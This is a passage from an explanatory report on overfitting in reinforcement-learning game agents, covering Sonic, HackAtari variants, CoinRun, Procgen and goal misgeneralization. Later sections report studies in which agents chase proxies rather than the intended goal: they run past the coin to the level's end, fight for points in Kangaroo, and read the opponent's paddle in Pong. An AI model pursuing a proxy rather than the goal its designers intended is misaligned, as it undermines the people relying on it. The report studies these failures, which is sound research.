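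In a 2016 paper quoted in the survey by Atrey and colleagues, Zahavy and colleagues had already proposed the same experiment. They suspected that a *Breakout* agent might overfit to the score and suggested training one without the pixels that display it.

The rectangle in the blackout test covered the score and rings as well as the time, so the improvement may not be due to the timer alone. The agents also trained without the scoreboard from the start, so the test doesn't measure how much any finished agent was using it. A researcher could test that by changing the clock while a trained agent plays, as Atrey and colleagues did with the score in *Amidar*.

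The improvement was also small compared with the generalization gap. Assuming a training reward of 5,000 for every agent, hiding the scoreboard reduced the gap from 3,948 to 3,859 for NatureCNN and from 3,870 to 3,750 for IMPALA, so about 97 percent of it remained. These figures may somewhat overstate the gap, because the test used several starting positions in each level, and an agent that starts partway through has less distance left to earn reward for. The scoreboard can still explain only a small part of the overfitting. The agents could also use the background as a guide or memorize the layouts, and they may never have learned some of the skills the new levels required.

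### Useful and misleading parts of an observation

Song and colleagues describe the general problem with a formula:

> observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here *s* is the true state of the game, including the positions of Sonic and the enemies. The function *f* turns it into the parts of the picture that have the same meaning on every level, such as the characters and items. The function *g_θ* turns it into the parts that vary with the level, θ, and are no use on other levels, such as the background. The function *h* combines the two into one picture.

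On a familiar level, the agent can infer the state from the background as reliably as from the useful parts. But *g_θ* is different on a new level, so what the agent learned about the old background is misleading. The timer fits this description less well, because its digits look the same on every level and only Sonic's position at a given time varies.

Song and colleagues prove that this kind of overfitting must occur in a simple control task with one training level. A version with a single number shows why. The agent sees two numbers and must choose an action that brings the state, *s*, to zero, so the correct action is −*s*. The first number is always *s*. The second is *s* on the training level but −*s* on the test level. The agent calculates its action like this:

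> action = −(k₁ × first number + k₂ × second number)

On the training level, any weights that add up to 1 work perfectly. If both weights start at zero, training increases them equally, because both numbers are equally helpful, and it stops when each weight is ½. With *s* = 10, the result is:

| Level | First number | Second number | Action | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
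| Test | 10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |

The agent is perfect in training and does nothing on the test level. If it trained on both levels, only k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0 would work on both, so it would have to learn to ignore the second number.

In a multi-step version of the control task, the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of misleading inputs, so four times as many would roughly double the gap. This may be a particular problem for agents that learn from detailed images, much of which is scenery.

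### Larger networks that memorized less

Song and colleagues often found that larger networks overfit less, even though they have more capacity to memorize. In the simple control task, adding layers reduced the gap between training and test performance, even though the extra layers did not allow the network to calculate anything new. Wider or deeper networks also generalized better in several simulated physics tasks, although the effect depended on the task and the type of layer.

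To test memorization directly, they showed networks only the misleading part of the observation, *g_θ*. A network could then do well only by memorizing each training level separately:

| Network | Approximate number of weights | Memorized | Failed to memorize |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 600,000 | 30 levels | 50 levels |
| IMPALA | 622,000 | 2 levels | 5 levels |
| IMPALA-LARGE | 823,000 | | 2 levels |

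The largest network memorized the least. Song and colleagues suggest the cause is *implicit regularization*, in which a network's design can steer training toward simpler solutions without an explicit penalty for complicated ones. They point in particular to residual connections, which let information skip some layers. IMPALA-LARGE has more of these than IMPALA.

In these artificial tasks, the useful and misleading parts of the picture always occupied separate halves. In Sonic they overlap and move, and IMPALA's advantage over NatureCNN was only 78 points with the scoreboard visible. An earlier study with mazes had found that larger networks memorized more, so the result may apply only to observational overfitting.

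Song and colleagues also tried to predict the generalization gap from the trained network alone, using formulas developed for supervised learning. The formulas did not work well for their agents, so researchers still needed separate test levels to measure the gap.

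## Atari agents tested on altered versions of their own games

Atrey and colleagues altered only the score display in *Amidar* while a trained agent played. Two other groups tested trained Atari agents on broader changes to their games, including new colors and new mazes.

### Training in one mode and testing in others

Many Atari cartridges contained several versions of a game, called modes, which players selected with switches on the console. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN agents in one mode of a game and tested them in others. The agents struggled in modes very similar to the one they had learned, which was evidence that DQN overspecialized.

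They then tried two standard remedies from supervised learning. L2 regularization adds a penalty for large weights to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

> penalized loss = ordinary loss + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …)

Here the *w*s are the network's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight then stays large only if that reduces the ordinary loss enough to offset the added penalty. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them.

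Few people used either method in deep reinforcement learning at the time. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) suggest this was because regularization has no visible benefit when the training and test environments are the same. They later found that both methods narrowed the generalization gap in CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels.

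Farebrother and colleagues found that regularization helped DQN learn more general features. When they reused those features and continued training on a similar task, the agent needed considerably less play to learn it. Joint training had a similar benefit for PPO on Sonic.

A low score in another mode is hard to interpret because the new mode may be more difficult. A person who had mastered the default version of a game might also do worse against faster enemies.

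### Making the games easier

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this ambiguity by making the games easier, or at least no harder. They argue that an agent that has learned the skills a game requires should do at least as well on a simplified version. The "intelligence" in their title means only the ability to adapt to simplifications that people handle easily.

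The altered games come from HackAtari, a tool introduced in *HackAtari* (2024). The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so HackAtari changes a game by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. Gym Retro reads the same kind of values to calculate rewards. By May 2025, HackAtari had more than 224 variants of over 33 games. In one variant of *Freeway*, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, all the cars stand still. A variant of *Kangaroo* removes the monkeys and falling coconuts that a mother kangaroo normally meets as she climbs to her baby. A variant of *Space Invaders* moves the player's shields three pixels to the right.

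### Pong with an opponent that stands still

*Pong* is the clearest case, because the change is small and the failure has a specific explanation. Each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21.

The computer opponent follows a fixed rule. It moves up if the ball is above its paddle and down if the ball is below, so its height on the screen usually matches the ball's. Blüml and colleagues changed this with a variant called LazyEnemy. They found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed and used it like this:

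```text
if the ball is moving toward the agent:
    put the opponent back at its previous height
```

In the altered *Pong*, the opponent freezes after each return until the ball comes back toward it. A player who understood the game would hardly need to adjust, because the opponent's position doesn't affect the ball's path after the return. The game may even be slightly easier, because the opponent no longer follows the ball while waiting for the next shot.

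Most of the agents collapsed:

| Agent | Original *Pong* | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

C51, MDQN and i-DQN are later variants of DQN. IMPALA is a training method that collects experience from many copies of a game at once. Its network is the deeper of the two designs that Song and colleagues compared on Sonic. An agent that presses buttons at random averages about −20.6 in both versions, so five of the six agents scored much closer to random play on the altered version than to their old scores.

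The explanation comes from a 2024 paper by some of the same researchers, which found that agents learned to use the opponent's paddle to judge the ball's height. Suppose an agent aims its own paddle at the average of the two heights:

| Version | Height of ball | Height of opponent | Agent aims at | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| LazyEnemy | 80 | 140 | 110 | 30 |

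The agent aims perfectly in the original game, so its reward doesn't show that half of its information comes from the wrong object. Researchers call a misleading cue like this one, or the on-screen timer in Sonic, a *shortcut*.

L2 regularization would not fix this simplified agent. When two inputs always match, the penalty is lowest if the network splits the weight equally between them, since ½² + ½² is less than 1² + 0². The penalty discourages memorization that relies on large weights, but when two cues are equally useful in training, it doesn't favor the one that will still work in a changed game.

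Saliency maps would not have revealed the problem either. A PPO agent's maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent appeared to attend to everything that mattered.

The shortcut proposed in 2024 is a better explanation for the agents' failure against a frozen opponent than unfamiliar images alone. Freezing the opponent does produce images that the agent never saw in training, and a network may respond badly to those for many reasons. But agents also play worse when the opponent is hidden, and the shortcut predicts both failures.

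Agents trained on the original game don't have to learn the shortcut. Blüml and colleagues also tested two versions of PPO that received pictures of the game's objects with the background removed. Their scores fell from 18 and 19 to about 12, but they still beat the lazy opponent comfortably. One trained for only 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million, so it may also have had less time to specialize.

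### How far the scores fell

The full experiment covered 17 games and 32 variants. The deep agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames, with sticky actions, and did not learn any further during the test. Blüml and colleagues reported the average of the middle half of each agent's scores, which keeps a few very lucky or unlucky episodes from distorting the result. The table gives scores on the original game and then on the variant, for three of the agents and for the people who played the same variants:

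| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | Different character | 10,212 → 3,812 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 1,358 → 20,384 |
| *Boxing* | Player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| *Breakout* | Paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| *Freeway* | Cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
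| *Frostbite* | Ice floes line up and stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| *Kangaroo* | No monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | Different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| *Space Invaders* | Shields move 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

A shift that many people would not notice cut DQN's score in *Space Invaders* by 89 percent. Earlier tests with sticky actions had shown that DQN was reacting to the screen in this game, and this result suggests that its reactions depended on objects being in almost exactly their usual positions.

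Color changes could be just as damaging. In *River Raid*, a flying game, the five agents tested scored between 11,000 and 17,500 with the normal colors and between 234 and 721 with new ones. Random button presses earned about 1,476 in the recolored game, more than any of the trained agents, apparently because the responses they had learned were harmful when the picture looked different.

Some agents scored as well or better on the altered games. PPO did as well as before in *Breakout* when all the bricks were red. In one variant of the shooting game *StarGunner*, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000, and IMPALA's from 167,000 to 878,000. IMPALA was the most robust of the deep agents. On average across the variants, it still scored above expert human players, but it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 variants that people also played.

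The *Freeway* results show that a single variant can be misleading. The collection has a second version with stationary cars, and its name suggests that they stop at the edge of the screen. PPO scored 39 there, better than its 31 in the original, but only 8 in the version in the table. IMPALA scored 11 in the second version and 35 in the one in the table. When the cars don't move, an agent that makes a bad choice may keep seeing the same picture and repeating the choice until time runs out, whereas moving traffic soon changes the picture and gives it another chance. This would explain how an agent can fail to cross a road with no moving traffic, and how a small difference in where the cars stand can decide the result.

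Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that work from the objects in a game instead of the raw picture. The most symbolic of these, called SCoBots, receive properties such as each object's position and choose actions with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. They had the smallest overall loss, about 20 percent, and lost less than 30 percent on 9 of the 15 variants. Color changes had little effect on the object-based agents, as expected, since a program had already identified the objects for them. Most gameplay changes still caused large drops, so identifying the objects for an agent did not ensure that it had learned how to use them.

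### The human comparison

To check that the variants were simpler, Blüml and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each person played one of 15 games. They practiced the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played a scored 15-minute session of it, and then played a variant for 15 minutes. They received £7 and a bonus of up to £3 for high scores. After excluding people who stopped playing or had technical problems, the researchers had results from 128 participants, eight or nine per game.

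People's average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in *Bank Heist*, where the variant replaces two banks with police cars that chase the player, and fell clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The researchers suggest that people were tired, or had learned a safe route that didn't work in the new maze. If the second explanation is right, people can overfit to a maze too, although the agents' scores fell much further.

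The study supports the claim that most variants are no harder for people. It is weaker as a comparison of how well people and agents adapt. Everyone played the original first, so some of the improvement on the variant may have come from practice, and the study had no control group that played the original again to measure this. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variant, while the agents could not. In addition, a sample information page for *Freeway* included a note to the player that all the cars had stopped, which no agent was told.

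The participants were also beginners, and a beginner has little to lose. The researchers measured each change in score after subtracting what random play would earn:

> change = [(variant score − random score on variant) − (original score − random score on original)] ÷ (original score − random score on original)

In *Pong*, people's scores rose from −15.2 on the original game to −12.2 on the variant. With so few players, this change of three points out of a possible 42 could easily be chance, but under the formula it is a 55 percent gain. PPO's fall from 18 to −15 is an 85 percent loss. On the variant, the people and most of the agents lost by similar margins.

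Some variants also award more points. Random play in *Asterix* earned 219 points in the original and 2,063 in the variant, so the easier scoring explains much of the human improvement. It also makes DQN's result look worse, because DQN's score fell even though points were easier to get.

None of these problems explains the agents' failures. When the boxer in *Boxing* was red, DQN, PPO and IMPALA each went from winning by more than 90 points to losing narrowly. A person who has practiced the game for half an hour doesn't forget how to play it because a color changes, whatever the exact size of the human improvement.

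### Does failing a variant count as overfitting?

One could object that the agents did what they were trained to do. The boxer was never red in training, so the agent had no reason to learn that its color doesn't matter. In the original *Pong*, watching the opponent earns as much reward as watching the ball. An agent that never trained for the altered game may fail in it without having memorized anything. In supervised learning, the test examples come from the same source as the training data, but no agent could have met the altered *Pong* during training. If the agent only had to play the original *Pong*, Whiteson and colleagues would call its reliance on the opponent *fitting*, not overfitting.

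Blüml and colleagues accept that an agent may fail a harder or very different task only because it adapts badly, but they argue that a simplified task requires no new skill. Someone who can cross a road full of moving cars can also cross one where the cars are still, so an agent that fails when the cars stop had not learned to cross the road in the way its score suggested. They say the agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons, and call this misalignment with the goal of the task.

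This argument depends on what counts as simple, and the human results show only what is simple for people. Human players already know that a red boxer is still a boxer and that a parked car won't hit them. An agent that starts with random weights can learn only from the training game, and a change that removes a difficulty for a person may give the agent a picture unlike any it has seen. The study therefore shows that the agents lack knowledge that people have, but not whether they could have acquired it from one unchanging game.

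The training game alone doesn't explain these failures, because agents trained on the same game didn't all fail in the same way. The two object-based versions of PPO coped with the lazy *Pong* opponent, and IMPALA lost only three points. Farebrother and colleagues also got more general features from DQN by changing only how it trained. The original games therefore allow more robust solutions, even if they don't reward agents for finding them.

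The variants also test different things, so a single verdict on all of them would be misleading. The *Ms. Pac-Man* test is close to the Sonic test because it changes only the layout. PPO scored 7,225 in the maze it trained on and between 326 and 357 in three others, where random play earned about 190 to 230. Most people would call a new maze an environment of the same kind, so this is overfitting in the sense used in this report. DQN also failed when the *Space Invaders* shields were moved by three pixels, an even smaller change that it should have handled.

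The *Kangaroo* result is closer to the point farming in Gym Retro than to overfitting. The game gives points for punching enemies as well as for reaching the baby, and Blüml and colleagues note that the agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. Removing the enemies took away the points the agents had learned to collect.

Blüml and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely test agents on held-out variants. They also warn that if HackAtari becomes popular, agents may overfit to its particular changes, much as entries in the Retro Contest did to the leaderboard levels.

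## Generated levels: mazes, CoinRun and Procgen

The three Sonic games gave OpenAI's benchmark only 58 levels. That was enough to show that agents did worse on new levels, but too few to show how the problem changes with the number of training levels. For example, nobody could test whether joint PPO would have overfitted less if it had trained on 500 levels instead of 47.

Procedural generation removes this limit. A generator is a program that builds a different level for each random seed, and the same level whenever a seed is reused. A researcher can reserve some seeds for training and others for testing, and make both sets as large as needed. Because both sets come from the same generator, the test levels are no harder on average than the training levels. With Sonic, harder test levels could have caused part of the difference in scores.

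### Mazes that an agent could only memorize

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues used generated mazes in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in April 2018, the same month as the Sonic benchmark. The agent moves around a grid. It should pick up two diamonds worth 1 point each, avoid two objects that cost 1 point each, and then take a key worth 0.1, which ends the episode. A perfect episode scores 2.1. An agent that hasn't taken the key after 200 steps loses a point. The easiest mazes are empty rooms of 9 by 9 squares, and the harder ones are 13 by 13, with scattered blocks or long tunnels.

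The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes. To measure how much a network could memorize, they also made a second version of the training mazes in which each object had an even chance of having its reward reversed. A diamond might add a point in one maze and subtract one in another. The reversals stayed the same whenever the agent returned to a maze. No general rule connects an object's appearance to its value in these mazes, so an agent can score well only by memorizing each maze.

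The table gives the results for the empty rooms. Each figure is an average over the three agents with the best training scores.

| Training mazes | Normal rewards, training | Normal rewards, test | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

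With normal rewards, all four agents had perfect training scores, but their test scores ranged from −0.1 to 2.1.

The random rewards show that the networks could memorize about 1,000 mazes almost perfectly. But agents trained on 1,000 normal mazes did nearly as well on new ones, so they hadn't just memorized the training mazes. Zhang and colleagues explain this by *inductive bias*, the kind of solution that a network's design favors. Their convolutional networks scan the whole picture with the same small filters, so what they learn about a diamond in one corner applies in every other corner. This suits a game where diamonds always have the same value.

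A fully connected network lacks this advantage because it has separate weights for each position in the picture. After training on 100 normal mazes, fully connected networks averaged 0.9 on new mazes, while the convolutional networks averaged 1.2. A larger type of convolutional network averaged 1.4, although it could also memorize more, scoring 1.6 on 10,000 random-reward mazes compared with 1.2 for the smaller type. A network's capacity to memorize is therefore a poor guide to how much it will memorize in practice.

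### Why added randomness missed the problem

Zhang and colleagues also tested two common ways of adding randomness during training, sticky actions and random starting positions. Agents trained with these methods scored a little better on new mazes but could still fit the random-reward mazes almost perfectly.

Randomness also failed to detect overfitting. The researchers retested agents trained without it on their training mazes, adding sticky actions. Agents that failed on new mazes still scored well. Sticky actions had exposed the Brute's memorization on Atari games, but a neural network can memorize in a way that still works under small disturbances.

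One agent was trained on ten tunnel mazes. In one of these mazes, it tried to move right, but the environment repeated its previous action and moved it up instead. The agent moved back down, tried again and went on to collect everything. It had learned something closer to a table of good moves for each square on and around its usual route than a memorized list of moves, so being one square off course did little harm. In a new maze, the same agent stayed in one corner, walking into walls until time ran out.

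When this agent started far from its usual position in a familiar maze, it achieved nothing, which revealed the problem. But random starts didn't reveal overfitting in agents trained on many random-reward mazes, because those agents could find their way from anywhere and had memorized only which objects to collect.

The researchers therefore recommended separate training and test levels even for games with randomness. They welcomed Gym Retro, which OpenAI announced while they were writing, as progress toward this. Their mazes are much simpler than console games, so their results don't show how many Sonic levels a network could memorize. However, *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* found a similar pattern in simulated control tasks, where agents overfitted at first but generalized well once the training data was varied enough. The agents overfitted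 more when they observed natural images.

### From generated levels to human-designed ones

A generator produces only the kinds of levels that its programmer thought of, so an agent may overfit to the generator. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues tested this in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) by training agents on generated levels and scoring them on human-designed levels. They wrote generators for four simple games, including versions of *Zelda* and *Frogger*. Each game also had five human-designed levels. The agents used A2C, which improves a policy directly, as PPO does.

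They first confirmed on *Zelda* that agents overfit to their training level. An agent trained on a single human-designed level scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level and between −0.58 and 0.07 on the other four, about the same as random play.

They then gave the agent a new generated level in every episode. In some runs the levels were always at the highest difficulty, 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In others the difficulty began at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. The table shows the better of these two methods for each game, with scores as a percentage of the maximum:

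| Game | New generated levels, highest difficulty | Human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|
| *Solarfox* | 63% | 45–76% |
| *Zelda* | 66% | 11–47% |
| *Boulderdash* | 28% | 10–20% |
| *Frogs* | 57% | 0% |

In *Solarfox*, where the player collects gems while dodging fireballs, the agent played human-designed levels about as well as generated ones, although this result comes from only one training run. In *Frogs*, the agent crossed the roads and rivers in 57 percent of the hardest generated levels but never won a human-designed one. One of the five human-designed levels has a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces. Justesen and colleagues couldn't fully explain the failures on the other four.

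Adjusting the difficulty made a large difference in *Frogs*, where agents trained only on the hardest levels never learned to win. It didn't work in *Boulderdash* because the agent started losing as soon as enemies and boulders appeared, so the difficulty never got past about 0.2.

The *Zelda* results suggest that the type of level can matter more than the number of levels. An agent trained on four human-designed levels scored 1.91 on the fifth, while the best agent trained on unlimited generated levels scored 0.96 after the same amount of training. On the hardest generated levels, the agent trained on human-designed levels scored 2.37 and the one trained on generated levels scored 4.28. One held-out level is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with those from the other games. A large generated test set is a good measure of generalization within one generator's output, and a few handmade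 levels can show whether the skill extends beyond it.

### CoinRun: counting the levels

In December 2018, OpenAI introduced CoinRun, a platform game it wrote to measure how test scores change with the size of the training set. Cobbe and colleagues say the Sonic benchmark most directly inspired their work on CoinRun. Three of them, Christopher Hesse, Oleg Klimov and John Schulman, had also worked on the Sonic benchmark.

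CoinRun is much simpler than Sonic. A character starts at the far left of the level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle or a monster kills the character, and the episode also ends after 1,000 timesteps. The coin is the only source of reward. The generator varies the length of the level, the height of the ground and the number of obstacles. Cobbe and colleagues kept the game easy enough that a sufficiently trained agent could master nearly every level, so a low test score would indicate overfitting rather than an impossible game.

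Nine agents were trained with PPO for 256 million timesteps each. Eight trained on sets ranging from 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth had an unlimited supply. The ninth agent played about 2 million different levels during training. An agent with only 100 levels would play each of them about 20,000 times if its episodes were as long as the ninth agent's.

The researchers then froze the networks and scored them on new levels. They repeated the experiment five times for each of two network designs, NatureCNN and the deeper IMPALA. These are the percentages of levels that the agents completed:

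| Training levels | NatureCNN, training | NatureCNN, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, more than twice as many as in the Sonic training set, both networks almost always succeeded on those levels but failed on a third of new ones. Even this result may overstate their skill, because running and jumping to the right is often enough to get the coin. OpenAI later trained an agent on a significantly harder version of CoinRun with the picture hidden, and it still got the coin in about half the levels.

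Cobbe and colleagues found substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000 training levels and noticeable overfitting even with 16,000. This description fits NatureCNN, whose generalization gap was 11.8 percentage points at 4,000 levels and 1.7 at 16,000. IMPALA's gap was only 1.8 points at 4,000 levels and practically disappeared at 16,000.

NatureCNN's training score fell as the number of training levels grew. With 16,000 levels, it failed on about 11 percent of familiar levels and 12 percent of new ones, so overfitting was no longer its main weakness. Training on more levels had replaced memorization with general skill, but the network still lacked the skill to solve the hardest levels. Using a deeper network helped more with those than adding levels did.

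The number of training levels an agent needs varies by game, so 4,000 is not a general threshold. In a maze game where the agent saw only nearby squares, IMPALA with added memory solved 99 percent of its 16,000 training mazes but only 87 percent of new ones. The gap closed at around 128,000 training mazes. Zhang and colleagues had needed only about 1,000 training levels for their empty rooms, where the agent could see everything.

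CoinRun tests agents zero-shot, with no training on the test levels, so they can't memorize the layouts as they could in the Sonic benchmark and the Retro Contest. But the test also doesn't measure how quickly an agent learns new levels, and faster learning was the main benefit of joint training on Sonic.

### Network size, regularization and random actions

A deeper version of the IMPALA network, with twice as many channels in each layer, did better still, although the gains were shrinking and training became slow.

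Cobbe and colleagues then tried several remedies from supervised learning on IMPALA agents with 500 training levels. L2 regularization and dropout, which had helped on Atari games, both reduced the gap, L2 regularization more than dropout. *Data augmentation* also helped. Here it meant covering random rectangles in each picture with random colors, so the network couldn't rely on any one patch of the screen. *Batch normalization*, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a common average and spread, helped too. Combining L2 regularization, augmentation and batch normalization worked only slightly better than using one of them, which suggests that they address much the same problem.

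Making the agent's actions more random improved the test score more than any of these methods. Either the environment sometimes replaced the agent's choice with a random action, or the training algorithm rewarded the agent for choosing less predictably. The two changes helped about equally, but both slowed learning, so these agents trained for twice as long.

This is consistent with the maze experiments, where randomness in training also improved test scores slightly but didn't reliably prevent or reveal memorization. Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit to vary widely between games.

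### Procgen: sixteen generated games

CoinRun was only one game, so a method could do well on it without being good at generalizing. A year later OpenAI included it in Procgen, a set of 16 games introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The others include a space shooter, a maze with a mouse and a piece of cheese, and a game where a fish grows by eating smaller fish. The designers imitated the style of many Atari and Gym Retro games and based two of the 16 directly on the work of Justesen and colleagues.

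The standard test of generalization trains a separate agent on 500 levels of each game for 200 million timesteps and then scores it on new levels without further learning. To average the games fairly, OpenAI converts each score, *R*, to a common scale:

> normalized score = (R − R_min) ÷ (R_max − R_min)

R_max is roughly the best possible score, and R_min is the score of an agent that can't see the screen. In CoinRun these are 10 and 5, so an agent that averages 8 has a normalized score of 0.6. Normalizing removes the part of the score that an agent can earn with moves that work on almost any level. A similar adjustment would have been useful for Sonic, where JERK scored well without using the screen image.

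Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, the *training* score also began to rise once the set was large enough. This rarely happens in supervised learning, where larger training sets are normally harder to fit. OpenAI attributes the rise to the many easy levels in a large set, where agents learn skills that help them with harder ones.

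An experiment with single levels supports this. OpenAI picked one difficult level from each of eight games, choosing levels where random play would almost never reach the reward. After 200 million timesteps, PPO had earned no reward on any of them. More varied training can therefore help with the original task as well as with new ones.

Another experiment imitated the usual Atari setup. The agent always began with the same level, moved on to the next when it succeeded, and started over when it failed. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when OpenAI put the levels in random order, almost nothing they had learned carried over. This is good evidence that a rising score in a game with a fixed order of levels can come from memorization alone. It doesn't prove that Atari agents memorize to the same extent, because each Atari game has its own variety.

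Larger networks again learned faster and generalized better. NatureCNN, the usual choice for Atari, almost completely failed to train on Procgen's varied levels.

PPO did better against Rainbow on Procgen than it had on Sonic. When both started from random weights, Rainbow had scored almost twice as much as PPO on the Sonic test levels. On Procgen, Rainbow with its default settings struggled to learn anything beyond trivial behavior, so OpenAI had to run it on eight parallel workers and average their updates. Even then, PPO was more consistent across the 16 games, although Rainbow did much better in several. The Sonic test rewarded fast learning on one fixed level, while Procgen gave agents 200 million timesteps on constantly changing levels, so the better algorithm for one is not necessarily better for the other.

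### Two later contests

Unity, which makes a widely used game engine, built Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional game in which an agent climbs a generated tower of up to 100 floors. The agent has to recognize objects, control its movement and plan ahead to get through the rooms. Unity ran a contest on the game in 2019 and tested the agents on towers they hadn't seen. Alex Nichol, first author on the Sonic report, won with an average of 19.4 floors.

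The Procgen competition at the NeurIPS conference followed in 2020. Entrants submitted code for training agents, and the organizers ran it on Procgen's 16 public games and on four games they kept secret. Each agent could train for only 8 million timesteps per game, a twenty-fifth of the usual amount, and on only 200 levels in the generalization test.

New levels test whether an agent has overfitted to the levels it trained on. The secret games also tested whether the agent's designers had tuned their methods too closely to the games they could see. The hidden levels in the Retro Contest final had tested this too, on a smaller scale.

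### When the coin moves

In every CoinRun level, training or test, the coin is at the right-hand end. An agent that has learned to get the coin and one that has learned to run right will therefore do equally well on both sets, so testing them on more levels from the same generator can't distinguish them.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues separated the two by training PPO agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels and testing them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

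Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and measured the results. Their agent collected the coin in 59.1 percent of 50,000 test levels. A simple script that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.5 percent, because the coin is often in its path. The difference could easily come from the agent being better at surviving rather than from seeking the coin. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it.

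Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. An agent that suffers a *capability* failure on a new level dies or gets stuck. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to achieve something other than what the reward was for. They make the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path, τ:

> goal misgeneralization: low test reward, and p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

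Here p_agent(τ) is the probability of the path if the agent is heading for some goal, averaged over possible goals, and p_device(τ) is its probability if the agent only follows fixed reactions to what is in front of it. The researchers calculated both in a small grid world. Paths that led efficiently to the wrong square got a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed, while the paths of an agent that wandered at random until it reached a memorized route got about 7 percent. The calculation is impractical for CoinRun, so there they relied on watching what the agent did.

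They also checked whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or just going right. When they made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But PPO also trains a second output that estimates future reward. This estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to it. The two parts of the agent had learned different cues, which is another reason for caution about the saliency map of the Sonic timer.

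The same problem appeared in other games. Agents trained in mazes with the cheese always in the top right corner kept going to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests but earned points only for the chests. After training on levels with few keys, it went out of its way on levels with many keys to collect more than it could use.

Whether this is overfitting depends on which levels count as the same kind. An agent trained on 16,000 or more levels has almost no generalization gap on new levels from the original generator. The training reward was never higher for reaching the coin than for reaching the right-hand end, so the agent could not learn which one its designers cared about. The lazy opponent in *Pong* raised the same difficulty. The question doesn't arise in this form for Sonic, because the benchmark rewards moving right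 and an agent that only runs right is doing what it should.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. Rohin Shah and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that spreading the coins over the last 20 percent of each training level was enough for agents to find a coin anywhere.

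Armstrong and colleagues tried to solve the problem without adding rewards for moved coins. Their program compared pictures from the new levels with pictures from training and produced two possible explanations for the reward: reaching the right-hand end or touching the coin. After a person chose one, the agent trained on the new levels with that as its reward and collected the coin 71.7 percent of the time. An agent that pursued both goals, with no help from a person, collected it 65.4 percent of the time. These are moderate gains over 59.1 percent, and they come from a company testing its own proprietary method.

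Changing the generator is simpler, but someone first has to notice what it never varies. CoinRun's generator, for example, varied the ground, obstacles and length of each level but always put the coin at the end.

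## Agents facing whole games they have never seen

A new game with its own rules is a harder test than a new level. When OpenAI released the full Gym Retro collection in May 2018, it wanted to study transfer between games "with similar concepts but different appearances", and expected to share its progress over the next year.

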